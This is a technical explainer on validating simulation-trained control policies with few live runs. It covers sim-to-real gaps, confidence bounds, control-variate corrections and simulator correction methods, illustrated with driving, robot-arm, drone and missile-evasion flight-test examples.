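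The track results don't give the car's failure rate over the whole scenario either. Six of the 23 live runs were unsafe, or 26 percent, but the team deliberately oversampled cases that failed in simulation. Reweighting the two rows to their simulated shares of 2 and 98 percent lowers the figure to about 8 percent. More than four fifths of that comes from a single run, the only unsafe one in the bottom row. Even 8 percent is probably too high, because ten of the 15 runs in that row were of marginal cases.

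### Failures that exist only in simulation, or only in reality

The three safe runs in the top row of the table may be false alarms, meaning simulated failures that don't happen in reality. The unsafe run in the bottom row is more worrying, because the simulator had predicted a closest distance of 5.85 metres and the real car came within 1.94. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, calls this second problem false confidence. It recommends counting both kinds of disagreement in paired runs, separately for routine scenarios and those near a pass-or-fail boundary.

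Some differences between simulated and live runs come from how the live test was carried out. In the Fremont study, the platform couldn't start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. To separate timing errors from simulator errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated several live runs again using their actual timings. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly represent a slight uphill slope.

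A failure can also recur for a different reason. After examining the recordings, the team attributed one unsafe run of a test case to the car's failure to detect the pedestrian, and another run of the same case to its hesitation between yielding and overtaking. Before counting a live failure as a successful prediction, testers should check whether it happened the same way as the simulated one.

Testers can reduce false alarms by repeating each simulated failure with small changes before they test it live. Fremont and colleagues suggest that cases whose simulated results vary little are more likely to recur on the track. A second simulator may also help, but Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that simulators can agree with each other without matching reality. A false alarm that survives these checks still shows the team where the simulator overstates the danger.

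False confidence is harder to reduce, because a search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. It may be a bigger problem for simulation-trained policies than it was for the car, because training discourages only those same failures. The software may also change after simulation. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, includes one participant's description of models behaving differently after engineers converted them to run on a vehicle's computer.

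*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) describes a more recent track test that used simulation to avoid dangerous live runs. The learned controller performs a J-turn, in which a car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards. The researchers simulated 1,152 combinations of road conditions, starting states and controller settings, and 16.9 percent met their standard, compared with a reported 90 percent success rate under training conditions. The 16.9 percent is not the success rate of one frozen policy, because the combinations included different settings for when the controller switches phases. It also gives every combination equal weight, however often it would occur in use.

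The choice of standard greatly affected which settings looked good. Under a looser score, which kept measuring the car's heading after the controller had finished, the best-rated setting was one in which no run completed the turn in time. A failure search using this score would have steered testers away from one of the worst settings.

The team then performed two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper, at a low speed where the simulator predicted the car could complete the turn without nearing its physical limits. The car turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within the 10-degree tolerance. But the peak sideways acceleration averaged 17.0 metres per second squared in the accepted simulated runs, compared with 1.6 and 4.9 on the real car, and the simulated body rolled only about a tenth as much as the real one. The real car's lower speed explains part of the difference in acceleration, but not why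 the simulated car rolled less under a larger force. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. A search for rollovers in this simulator would therefore be unreliable, even though the simulator predicted the turn itself well.

Neither live run tested a predicted failure, and the paper proposes trials in the regions with low simulated success as a next step. In its simulations, a boundary search that began at the extremes of the conditions needed 631 of the 1,152 runs and found 181 of the 195 successful ones, but missed two small, isolated areas of success. A boundary search could also miss an isolated area of failure.

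### Splitting the budget

A search depends on the simulator, so some live runs should go to places that the search doesn't flag as dangerous. In the earlier example with 125 cells and 24 live points, testers could draw 12 points from the visited states and spread the other 12 over distinct cells.

For the common error, the chance of missing both faulty cells is (113/125) × (112/124), or 82 percent, in the matrix half and 0.88^12, or 22 percent, in the visited half. Both halves miss them 18 percent of the time, so the chance of catching the error is 82 percent. For the single rare cell, the chance of catching the error is 1 − (113/125) × 0.999^12, or 11 percent.

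| Division of 24 live points | Chance of catching the common error | Chance of catching the rare error |
|---|---|---|
| All in the matrix | 35% | 19% |
| Half and half | 82% | 11% |
| All from visited states | 95% | 2% |

Consequence weights can help choose between these plans. Suppose the two errors are equally likely to exist. The even split is then better than drawing every point from visited states if missing the rare error would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as missing the common one. It is better than the full matrix if missing the rare error would be less than about 5.6 times as bad.

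If the rare error would do far more harm than the common one, testers can concentrate the matrix half on dangerous cells. Suppose they give high consequence weights to 20 of the 125 cells and put all 12 matrix points there. The chance of catching an error in one rarely visited cell among those 20 rises from 11 to about 60 percent. The 12 draws from visited states still have a 78 percent chance of catching the common error elsewhere. A rare error in any of the other 105 cells would have only a 1 percent chance of being caught. Moving two of the 12 matrix points to those cells would raise that chance to just 3 percent, so 24 live runs offer little protection against a rare failure that the testers didn't anticipate and the simulator didn't reveal.

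## How many live runs are needed, and how far can simulated runs stretch them?

A policy that fails in 5 percent of live runs has a 29 percent chance of completing 24 runs without a failure. A few dozen clean runs therefore do not rule out a failure rate that many programmes would reject. Simulated runs can make the estimate of a policy's average score more precise, but the gain depends on how well the simulator predicts individual runs.

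### Live runs alone

If runs fail independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 24 clean runs, the bound is 11.7 percent. One failure among the 24 raises it to 18.3 percent. A team needs 59 clean runs to get the bound below 5 percent and 299 to get it below 1 percent.

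*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating the reliability of trained policies, calculates how many more runs each failure requires. To show with 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent, testers need 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. They have to fix the number of runs in advance. If they plan 45 runs and extend to 77 after a single failure, a policy that fails 5 percent of the time will pass in 14.5 percent of campaigns rather than 10 percent.

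The bound applies only to the mix of scenarios the team drew the starts from, so 24 clean runs against distant missiles give no bound for close ones. It also assumes the runs are independent, but runs on the same sortie share the weather and the aircraft's condition. If the 24 runs come from six sorties of four, and results within a sortie have a correlation of 0.2, they count as roughly 15 independent runs, and the bound becomes about 18 percent.

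### Correcting a simulated average

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of live results to correct a large number of simulated ones. It works like this:

1. Draw many starting conditions at random from the scenario mix, and pick n of them at random for live runs.
2. Simulate the policy from all of them, which gives n paired simulated runs and N extra ones.
3. Fly the n live runs.
4. Subtract the simulated score from the live score in each pair, and average the differences.
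5. Add this average difference to the average of the extra simulated runs.

With Y for a live score and f for a simulated one, the estimate is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

In an invented example, the closest missile distance averages 72 metres over 24 live runs and 80 metres over the simulated runs paired with them. Over 5,000 extra simulated runs, it averages 90 metres. The simulator overstates the distance by 8 metres on the paired starts, so the estimate is 90 − 8 = 82 metres. The estimate is higher than the live average because the team happened to draw hard starts, on which the simulated aircraft also did worse than usual.

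The simulator's bias cancels because the paired and extra simulated runs have the same expected average. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) makes the more general point that estimates using a low-compute engineering model stay unbiased even when that model is wrong.

With many simulated runs, the variance of the unbiased estimate is about the variance of Y − f, the difference between live and simulated scores, divided by the number of live runs n. The simulator therefore helps only if these differences vary less than the live scores do. If live and simulated scores have equal variance, this requires a run-level correlation ρ above 0.5. Below 0.5, adding the simulated runs makes the estimate less precise than the live average.

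### How much a simulated run is worth

Testers can avoid this loss by giving the simulated runs a weight β, a technique known as *control variates*:

estimate = (live average) − β × [(simulated average on paired runs) − (simulated average on extra runs)]

Setting β to 0 gives the live average, and setting it to 1 gives the estimate in the previous formula. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, work out the best value. If σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the live and simulated scores, the variance is

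(σ_Y² − 2βρσ_Yσ_f + β²σ_f²)/n + β²σ_f²/N

It is smallest when

β = [N/(n + N)] × ρσ_Y/σ_f

and its value is then

(σ_Y²/n) × [1 − ρ²N/(n + N)]

The first factor is the variance of live runs alone. Dividing n by the bracketed term gives the number of live runs that would be equally precise without simulated runs. The table shows the result for 24 paired runs.

| Run-level correlation ρ | 24 extra simulated runs | 240 extra | Unlimited |
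|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 31 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 35 | 57 | 67 |
| 0.95 | 44 | 134 | 246 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulated runs add the equivalent of only eight live runs. A few hundred simulated runs give most of the possible gain unless the correlation is very high.

In the missile example, suppose live and simulated distances both have a standard deviation of 30 metres, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The best weight is then about 0.8, and the estimate is 72 + 0.8 × 10 = 80 metres. Its standard error is 3.7 metres, compared with 3.9 for the unweighted estimate and 6.1 for the live runs alone.

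The ρ in the formula is the correlation between single runs of one policy. Neither the high correlations across policies in earlier sections nor correlations across tasks can replace it. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026), for example, reports a correlation of 0.97 over 22 robot-task combinations, but each point is the score for a whole task.

The correlation also depends on which score is used. *Multifidelity Monte Carlo for Efficient Estimation of Drag-Coefficient Statistics* (2026), a study of satellite aerodynamics, notes that a fast model can predict a quantity well but its square badly. The correlation can also fall when testers turn a distance into a pass or a fail. Suppose live and simulated missile distances follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, and the closest 5 percent of runs in each count as hits. The correlation between live and simulated hits is then only about 0.47, so 24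 pairs are worth about 31 live runs for estimating the hit rate, compared with 67 for the average distance.

A team doesn't know ρ in advance and can't measure it well with 24 pairs. A measured value of 0.8 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.59 to 0.91, so the pairs could be equivalent to between 37 and 139 live runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, estimates that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs.

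The weight must also be estimated from data. According to *Active Pilot Sampling for Multi-fidelity Estimation in Stochastic Optimization* (2026), the final estimate is unbiased if the weights are independent of the samples used in it. Luo, Yang and colleagues consider the bias very small when the same pairs are used for both the weight and the final estimate. With 24 pairs and bell-shaped scores, uncertainty in the weight adds about 5 percent to the variance, enough to cancel the gain at a correlation of 0.2.

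### Savings on a robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, researchers at Princeton and three other institutions tested the unweighted method, which they call SureSim, on two robot-arm policies. One had learned to put a tomato on a plate from 200 demonstrations, and the team tested whether it could handle other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy that the team had trained further to put things in a box, using seven objects. The test set had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and the team made a 3D model of each from a single image. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with credit for partial success.

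Each experiment used 60 pairs. For the tomato policy, each live score averaged results from five starting positions, so 60 pairs took 300 robot trials. Averaging the simulated scores over slightly altered starts removed much of the random variation that would have lowered the correlation.

| Policy and starts | Extra simulated scores | ρ | Live effort saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five starts per object | 700 | 0.70 | Over 25% |
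| π0, one of four starts | 2,100 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, one of the three easier starts | 2,100 | −0.05 | None |

Under the control-variate formula, the tomato policy's 60 pairs would be worth about 110 live scores, a saving of 45 percent. The measured saving was smaller mainly because of how SureSim calculates its intervals. The method tests every possible average m using a hypothetical gambler who bets half a stake on scores above m and half on scores below it. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a one in ten chance of ever multiplying the stake tenfold. The method discards every m at which the stake grows that much, and the remaining values form a 90 percent interval.

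This interval is valid for any number of runs, provided the scores have known limits. For missile distance, testers would have to set a cap, such as 500 metres. But the interval is wide, because the difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1, while a single score ranges only from 0 to 1.

The control-variate intervals in *Sim2Val* can be narrower, but they depend on a variance estimated from the pairs. The SureSim team tested these intervals on artificial data with 100 pairs. In some settings, the intervals contained the true average less often than they should have, and the problem grew with the number of simulated runs. A programme that needs a defensible bound from 24 pairs should prefer the wider interval.

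The last row of the table leaves out the hard fourth start. The arm averaged 0.98 on the remaining starts, so its live scores had almost no variation for the simulator to predict. The correlation of 0.59 therefore came largely from the difference between hard and easy starts. Testers can get this benefit without pairing by stratifying the live runs. If they have already done so, simulated runs add only what the simulator predicts within each group, so the savings from the two methods can't simply be added together.

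The paired and extra objects may also have come from different distributions, which would violate an assumption of the method. The extra objects came from a public collection. In the experiment with four starts, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on models of the real objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. If the collections differ, the estimate moves by about five points for reasons unrelated to the robot. A flight team can avoid this by drawing all its starts from one scenario mix.

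### Larger gains in driving and fine manipulation

*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger gain in precision. A robot arm controlled by either π0 or its successor π0.5 had to grasp an E-shaped object. For each policy, the team collected three sets of 20 pairs, ran 1,000 extra simulations, and measured a reference success rate over 300 live runs.

| Policy | Live runs only | With simulation | Reference |
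|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75, 55, 75% | 70, 66, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65, 65, 55% | 57, 57, 62% | 60.3% |

The standard deviation of the three estimates fell from 11.5 to 2.6 points for π0.5 and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0. By the variance formula, the reduction for π0.5 would require a correlation of about 0.98 between simulated and live outcomes. But the outcomes differed in 19 of the 60 pairs for π0.5 and in 15 of 60 for π0, which gives correlations of only 0.32 and 0.48. Even with the best weighting, 20 pairs would give about the same precision as 22 live runs for π0.5 and 26 for π0.

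Xu and colleagues give the unweighted formula, which should have made the estimates slightly less precise than live runs alone, with a standard error of about 12 points instead of 10 for π0.5. Under that formula, three estimates would be as close together as the published ones about 4 percent of the time for π0.5 and 6 percent for π0. Either they were close by chance, or the calculation differed from the formula. With 20 pass-or-fail pairs and one shared simulated average, the formula can only produce estimates that differ by multiples of 5 points, but the published estimates were 70, 66 and 71. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much precision simulated runs typically add.

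The driving results in *Sim2Val* are stronger. Luo, Yang and colleagues compared real drives with simulated ones, using the same driving policy in both. The real and simulated values for the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections had a correlation of 0.995. With 781 extra simulated runs, 138 pairs of real and simulated runs gave an estimate as precise as one from 807 live runs. The simulator reconstructed each real scene from a recording, including the other traffic. Missile-evasion testers could similarly replay the recorded start and wind of a flight, but the policy's response would still depend on the modelled aerodynamics.

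The third experiment is closer to the missile-evasion software, because it tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. A four-legged robot had to move at a commanded velocity for two seconds, and the score was its average velocity error. The correlation over 200 pairs was 0.07, so 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by only 0.3 percent.

The team then trained a function on 50 of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. The paper says that matching the improvement without simulation would have taken 38 percent more real tests. That figure compares 200 live runs with 145 pairs and leaves out the 50 training pairs, which bring the total to about 195. The published variance fell by only 6 percent, equivalent to about 12 extra live runs.

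This result comes from one robot and one score, but a programme with simulation-trained software should not plan on fewer live runs until it has measured its own run-level correlation. Testers can measure it on the first dozen or so pairs of simulated and live runs, and continue with live runs alone if it looks low.

### When no live run fails

Simulation is least useful for lowering the zero-failure bound. Suppose all 24 live runs and their paired simulated runs succeed. Every difference is zero, so a standard error calculated from these differences is also zero. The estimated failure rate is then the simulated one, with an interval that looks very narrow.

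Even if the aircraft and simulator agree in all 24 pairs, the aircraft could still fail where the simulator succeeds in up to 11.7 percent of runs, at 95 percent confidence. The live failure rate could therefore be as high as the simulated rate plus 11.7 percentage points, which is no better than the bound from live runs alone. More simulated runs would not change this. Comparing the closest missile distance in each pair can give earlier warning of a problem, but an average distance doesn't bound the failure rate without assumptions about how distances vary.

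### Conditions for a valid correction

Each live run and its paired simulated run need to start from the same state. *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (2026) explains that the high-fidelity and low-fidelity models must share randomly sampled inputs for the variance to fall. If the starting states don't match, the paired results have little correlation and the simulated runs barely reduce the variance.

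In flight testing, the paired simulations start from the conditions recorded at handover. If the crew tends to hand over 100 metres lower than planned, the paired simulations will start lower than the extra ones. The method will then wrongly adjust the estimate upwards, as if the lower starts were an unlucky draw of hard ones. Testers can prevent this by adding typical handover errors to the starts of the extra simulations.

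The policy and the simulator must also stay fixed. If engineers update the policy after 12 of the 24 flights, the differences come from two versions of the policy, with only 12 pairs each. A change to the simulator is easier to handle, since testers can rerun all the simulations. But if engineers tuned the simulator on the same live runs, the differences may be smaller than they would be on new flights, so the team needs fresh pairs, as it does for validation.

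### Hand-picked test points

The correction assumes that the live points represent the scenario mix. Luo, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real test data often over-represents interesting or safety-critical scenarios. In the earlier stratified example, the live-minus-simulated difference averaged −5.25 metres over the scenario mix but ranged from 0 for turns at height to −30 for low dives, so live points drawn too heavily from either scenario would bias the correction.

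If the team flies six runs from each of the four groups and takes a plain average, the expected difference is −12.5 metres, and the estimated missile distance will be 7.25 metres too low on average. Extra simulated runs narrow the interval but don't correct this error.

Reweighting fixes this if the team drew the starts at random within each group. Each difference gets the same weight p/q as in importance sampling:

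estimate = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] (Y_i − f_i)

The expected correction is again −5.25 metres. If the differences within each group have a standard deviation of 10 metres, the correction's standard error is 2.5 metres, compared with 2.0 metres for 24 runs divided in proportion to the shares.

Reweighting can't help if the team flies only turns and weaving, because the dives then have no chance of selection. It also fails if an experienced tester picks six low dives that look informative, because nobody knows the probability of that choice. Runs picked this way are still useful for finding faults, but they have to stay out of the average. The same applies to points the team chooses in response to earlier results, unless it draws them at random with recorded probabilities. If some starts are too dangerous to fly, the team should also remove them from the extra simulations, so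 that both sets of runs cover the same conditions.

### Why an average does not certify a region

Even a precise and unbiased estimate of the average failure rate can hide a region where the policy often fails. Low dives make up 5 percent of runs, so if the policy fails in 40 percent of them and nowhere else, its overall failure rate is 2 percent. A proportional plan of 24 runs would include about one low dive. If that run succeeds, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate in low dives is still 95 percent.

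*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, has the same difficulty with individual tasks. After ten runs of a task, a success rate near 50 percent is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, although the average over all tasks is much more precise. The paper recommends at least 100 runs of a task before drawing conclusions about it.

The team needs 24 clean runs in a group to give that group the 11.7 percent bound. It needs about 36 in each group, or 144 in total, for all four bounds to hold together with 95 percent confidence. A correlation measured over the whole scenario mix doesn't reduce these numbers, because it may reflect only how well the simulator distinguishes turns from dives. The overall correlation could be high even if the simulator can't predict which low dives fail.

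## How is the simulator corrected at the states that matter?

When a live run and its simulated counterpart end differently, the cause may lie several seconds before the two visibly separate. Engineers therefore look for the states where the simulator goes wrong, decide which errors matter, and use live data to correct them. A policy retrained in the corrected simulator may then fly into states where nobody has checked the simulator.

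### Locating the error

*One-step replay* measures simulator error at each recorded state:

1. Set the simulator to a state logged in flight.
2. Apply the action logged at that moment.
3. Subtract the simulator's next state from the logged next state.
4. Repeat for every step and average the differences within each region.

Every step starts again from a live state, so an error in the turn can't spill over into the measurement of the dive.

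Replay shows where the simulator's errors arise, and running the policy freely in simulation and in flight shows their total effect, because the errors accumulate. Suppose the simulator leaves out drag that slows the real aircraft by 0.5 metres per second every second. After one step of 0.1 seconds, the simulated speed is off by 0.05 metres per second and the position by 2.5 millimetres. After ten seconds, if nothing counteracts the error, the differences are 5 metres per second and 25 metres, and the policy is responding to a different situation. If the policy adds throttle in flight to hold the aircraft's speed, the two flight paths look alike and only the throttle settings differ.

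The effect of the missing drag over a single step may be too small to measure. If each speed reading has a random error of 0.1 metres per second, the difference between two readings has an error of about 0.14, nearly three times the effect of the drag. Replaying ten logged actions in a row raises the effect to 0.5 while the measurement error stays at 0.14, so clips of about a second are a practical compromise. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) varies the clip length at random so that no single length biases the result. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a second simulator in place of reality and found that the average position error in replays of a humanoid robot grew from 20 millimetres after a quarter of a second to 81 after a full second.

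Replay also requires the full state. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) trained a robot to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. The team couldn't track how the rope was bent at each moment, so they compared whole runs instead. An aircraft has hidden states too. If its control surfaces respond 0.2 seconds after a command, then at ten steps per second the state includes the last two commands. Resetting the simulator without them will produce an error that doesn't come from its physics.

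Engineers can rank the errors by their effect on the outcome using g from the simulation lemma, with loss in place of reward. To calculate g, they continue the simulation many times from the logged next state and from the simulated one, then compare the average losses. The consequence weights in the loss apply where the aircraft fails, which may not be where the simulator errs. For example, the simulator may err during a slow turn at height that ends in a crash near the ground.

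Here are invented results for a 300-step run.

| Region | Steps per run | Error in acceleration (m/s²) | Loss added by each step, per 1,000 runs | Total loss added, per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle flight | 108 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Hard turn at height | 99 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Steep dive | 48 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Low and slow | 45 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9 |

The simulator's largest physical error is in gentle flight, where it hardly matters. Error does the most harm per step in the dive, but the aircraft spends twice as long in hard turns, so the turns do more harm in total and engineers should correct them first. The calculation takes little compute compared with the missile-evasion training, which used billions of simulated missions. Twenty live runs contain 6,000 steps, and 1,000 continuations from each of the two next states at every step would take 12 million simulated runs.

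### Fitting physical parameters

The simplest correction is to refit parameters that the simulator already contains. SimOpt, an early method from Chebotar and colleagues, does this using the policy's own live runs. Engineers start with a range of plausible values for each parameter and train a policy across that range. They run the policy on the real robot a few times, then simulate it with thousands of parameter combinations and shift the range towards the combinations whose runs resemble the live ones. They limit each shift so that the new range stays close to the one in which the policy trained. Then they retrain the policy and repeat.

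Each update used three live runs and 9,600 simulated parameter samples. The robot with the peg missed the hole at first. After two updates (six live runs), it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, or 90 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 68 to 99 percent. A second robot opened a drawer in all 20 trials after one update.

However, parameters can compensate for each other. In the peg task, the compliance of the robot's joints (how far they give under load) and their damping had somewhat opposite effects, so more damping could offset too much compliance. An aircraft simulator could have the same problem with thrust and drag. These are equal at constant speed, so a simulator that overstates both by 10 percent will still match the flight. The error appears only when the policy dives with the throttle closed.

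### Learning what the equations leave out

Sometimes no choice of parameters reproduces the flight, because the simulator's equations leave out a physical effect. A *residual model*, a function learned from live data, adds the missing part to the simulator's prediction. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) used residual models to prepare Swift, an autonomous racing drone, for races against three human champions.

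The team trained a policy in simulation, flew it three times around the real track, and recorded about 50 seconds of flight. For the dynamics, they calculated the difference between real and simulated acceleration at 800 to 1,000 recorded points. To correct a new simulated step, the simulator finds the five most similar recorded points and adds the average of their differences. A second model reproduces the errors in the drone's estimates of its own position, speed and attitude. Because these errors varied from run to run, the model is a Gaussian process, which can generate many plausible patterns of error.

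The policy then trained further in the corrected simulator, for a fifth as many steps as in its original training. Swift won 15 of 25 races. The races don't show how much the correction contributed, but a separate simulated experiment gives some idea. When the team added realistic aerodynamics or sensing errors, Swift's method completed a lap and three other methods did not. The comparison favoured Swift because the other methods had no live data. In a follow-up with sensing errors only, the other methods received the same model of those errors and got further, but Swift was still the only one that reliably finished.

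Kaufmann and colleagues deliberately fitted the dynamics to one track, just as the human pilots had practised on it for a week. The drone passes through much the same states on every lap, so 50 seconds of flight can cover most of them. Missiles arrive from different directions and distances, so three evasions would cover a much smaller share of the states the policy reaches. The averaging method also has no distance limit, so in a state unlike any in the data, the simulator still adds the average of the five nearest points, however far away they are. Engineers could avoid this by reducing the correction to zero as the distance to the nearest data grows.

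### Correcting the commands

Gao and colleagues correct the action instead of the predicted state. If s is the state, a the policy's action and f the original simulator, the corrected simulator computes

next state = f(s, a + Δ(s, a))

where Δ is a learned adjustment. For example, if the simulated motors are too strong, Δ learns to weaken the commands to the legs until the simulated robot fails to jump just as the real one does. To train Δ, the team resets the simulator to logged states and uses reinforcement learning to reward adjustments that bring the simulated next state close to the logged one, with a penalty for large adjustments. They then fix Δ and retrain the policy in the corrected simulator. The real robot runs the new policy without Δ, since its motors already behave like real motors.

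Gao and colleagues compared three corrections by replaying recorded actions, again using a second simulator in place of reality. The table gives the average position error in millimetres.

| Correction | After 0.25 s | After 0.5 s | After 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 33.3 | 80.8 |
| Fitted physical parameters | 19.4 | 32.1 | 77.6 |
| Residual added to the next state | 24.4 | 36.5 | 68.1 |
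| Adjusted actions | 19.9 | 26.8 | 37.9 |

The adjusted actions made no difference to the error after a quarter of a second, but halved it after a full second. A one-step comparison would probably have missed this improvement.

Live data were much harder to collect. The team estimated that correcting all 23 joints would take more than 400 recorded motions, and two robots broke during data collection, so they corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recorded motions. After retraining, the average position error in a live kick fell from 61 to 50 millimetres. For a one-legged celebration pose that wasn't used to fit the correction, it fell from 159 to 112 millimetres. The team reported no measure of spread for these averages and didn't include the other two corrections in the live comparison.

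An action correction can fix only simulator errors that a different command would remove. For example, if the simulated aircraft can't turn as tightly as the real one, no command within the simulated limits will reproduce the real aircraft's tightest turn.

### Choosing manoeuvres that reveal the parameters

The policy's own runs may say little about an important parameter, as with thrust and drag at constant speed. Engineers can then choose live manoeuvres for what they reveal. *Fisher information* measures how much a run can reveal about a parameter θ. If random disturbances change the next state by a standard deviation of σ at each step, it is

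information = (1/σ²) Σ (change in the predicted next state per unit change in θ)²

with the sum over all steps. An unbiased estimate of θ can't have a standard error smaller than 1/√information.

Suppose 1 percent more drag lowers the speed at the next step by 0.001 metres per second in gentle flight and by 0.004 in a fast dive, and gusts change the speed by about 0.1. After 300 steps, the smallest possible standard error for drag is 5.8 percent in gentle flight and 1.4 percent in the dive, so it would take 16 gentle flights to match the precision of one dive.

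With several parameters, the information becomes a matrix F. The diagonal of its inverse, F⁻¹, gives the smallest possible variance for each parameter, and engineers can choose the run that minimizes the sum of these variances. If thrust and drag always change the speed in opposite directions and in a fixed ratio, F has no inverse, because no amount of such data can separate their effects. A run that includes both full and closed throttle separates them.

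*ASID* (Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate exploration policy in simulation to produce informative live runs. In the paper's example, a robot must hit a ball to a particular place without knowing the ball's mass. A policy trained for that task will almost certainly fail, but nearly any contact with the ball reveals the mass. An inaccurate simulator can therefore be good enough for planning the exploration. In four tasks, including balancing a rod and playing shuffleboard, a single live episode typically gave enough data. The method assumes that the simulator can match reality with the right parameters, so it can't correct for an effect the simulator leaves out.

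An exploration policy for a legged robot can behave erratically, so Sobanbabu and colleagues keep an existing walking policy and choose only its commands, such as speed and gait. They first estimate the simulator's parameters from ordinary live runs, then use the estimates to choose more informative commands. Their experiments included a four-legged robot carrying a 4.7-kilogram load, about a third of its weight. They report that policies trained with the resulting parameters outperformed the alternatives by 42 to 63 percent across several movement tasks.

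Both methods weight all parameters equally, but a tester cares most about those that affect the policy's score. If w lists how much the simulated score changes per unit of each parameter, the tester can choose the run that minimises wᵀF⁻¹w, a lower bound on the variance in the predicted score caused by parameter uncertainty. Parameters that barely affect this policy's score then have little influence on which run is chosen. The X-62A's crew could fly many of these manoeuvres by hand, leaving more of the policy's live runs for validation.

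### A better policy or a better prediction?

The live results for SimOpt, Swift and the humanoid robot measure how well a retrained policy did its task. They don't measure how closely the corrected simulator predicts that policy's score, which is what a tester needs to know. A policy may learn to dodge well in a simulator that predicts its survival 30 points too low.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that robot-arm policies can improve without any correction to the simulator. The policies train by reinforcement learning in simulation, with an extra penalty for departing from live demonstrations, of which each task has 20 to 50. Compared with training on live and simulated demonstrations alone, average live success over four tasks rose from 40 to 64 percent for OpenVLA, a policy that follows written instructions, and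 from 46 to 66 percent for π0.5. Each figure comes from one trained policy and 164 live trials. Developers have good reason to use such a method, but it does not make the simulator better at predicting live results.

More realistic images don't correct the simulator's dynamics either. Sato and colleagues used their reconstruction of a workspace only to render images, and ran the physics on a simplified scene containing the robot, the movable objects and a supporting surface.

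### When a corrected simulator changes the policy

The old policy turned hard because hard turns worked better in the simulator than in reality. If engineers correct the simulated turn and retrain the policy, the new one may dive instead, into states with little live data. In those states, training will again favour any manoeuvre whose simulated results are too good.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this feedback with an algorithm that repeats the following round:

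1. Train a policy in the current simulator.
2. Collect live transitions, half of them from running that policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution over states and actions.
3. Add these to the transitions from all earlier rounds.
4. Refit the simulator to the combined data.

The half of the data collected with the current policy shows how accurate the simulator is in the states that policy reaches. The exploration half ensures that the simulator is also fitted to data from states the policy avoids, perhaps because the simulator wrongly predicts poor results there. Exploration data can come from an expert's demonstrations, which a test pilot could provide for an aircraft.

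The guarantee compares the policies from this process with any other policy π′. If J is the total discounted cost on the real system, the best policy produced in any round satisfies

J(best) ≤ J(π′) + ε_train + c × H × (ε_model + ε_regret)

Here ε_train is how far training fell short of π′ inside the fitted simulators, averaged over the rounds. The factor c is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π′ uses a pair to how often the exploration distribution includes it. H is γC/(1 − γ)², where C is the range of possible costs per step. ε_model is the average error of the best single simulator in the allowed family that engineers could have fitted to all the data. The last term, ε_regret, is the extra error from fitting each simulator before the next round's data arrive, and it shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue.

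For a simulator fitted once, the corresponding limit also depends on how often the finished policy enters states that the original data rarely covered. If the policy enters states with no data, the limit is infinite. Refitting the simulator in repeated rounds removes this dependence, because each round adds data from the states the new policy visits.

The guarantee requires that some simulator in the family fit the combined data well, that the fitting method keep ε_regret shrinking, that training find a good policy in each round, and that the exploration distribution cover what a good policy would do. No simulator in the family has to match reality exactly, which is what "agnostic" means in the title. If the policies remain poor although training and exploration were adequate, no simulator in the family fits the data well, and the engineers need better equations. The guarantee covers the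 best policy of the sequence, which may not be the last one, although Ross and Bagnell found that the last often did equally well.

The limit is too loose to use as a number. With γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, H is 9,900. If c is 4, guaranteeing a total cost within 5 points of π′ on a scale of 100 would require a combined error of at most about 0.00013. On the same measure, an error of one percentage point in a single transition probability counts as 0.02. The useful part is the advice to collect data from each new policy and keep exploring.

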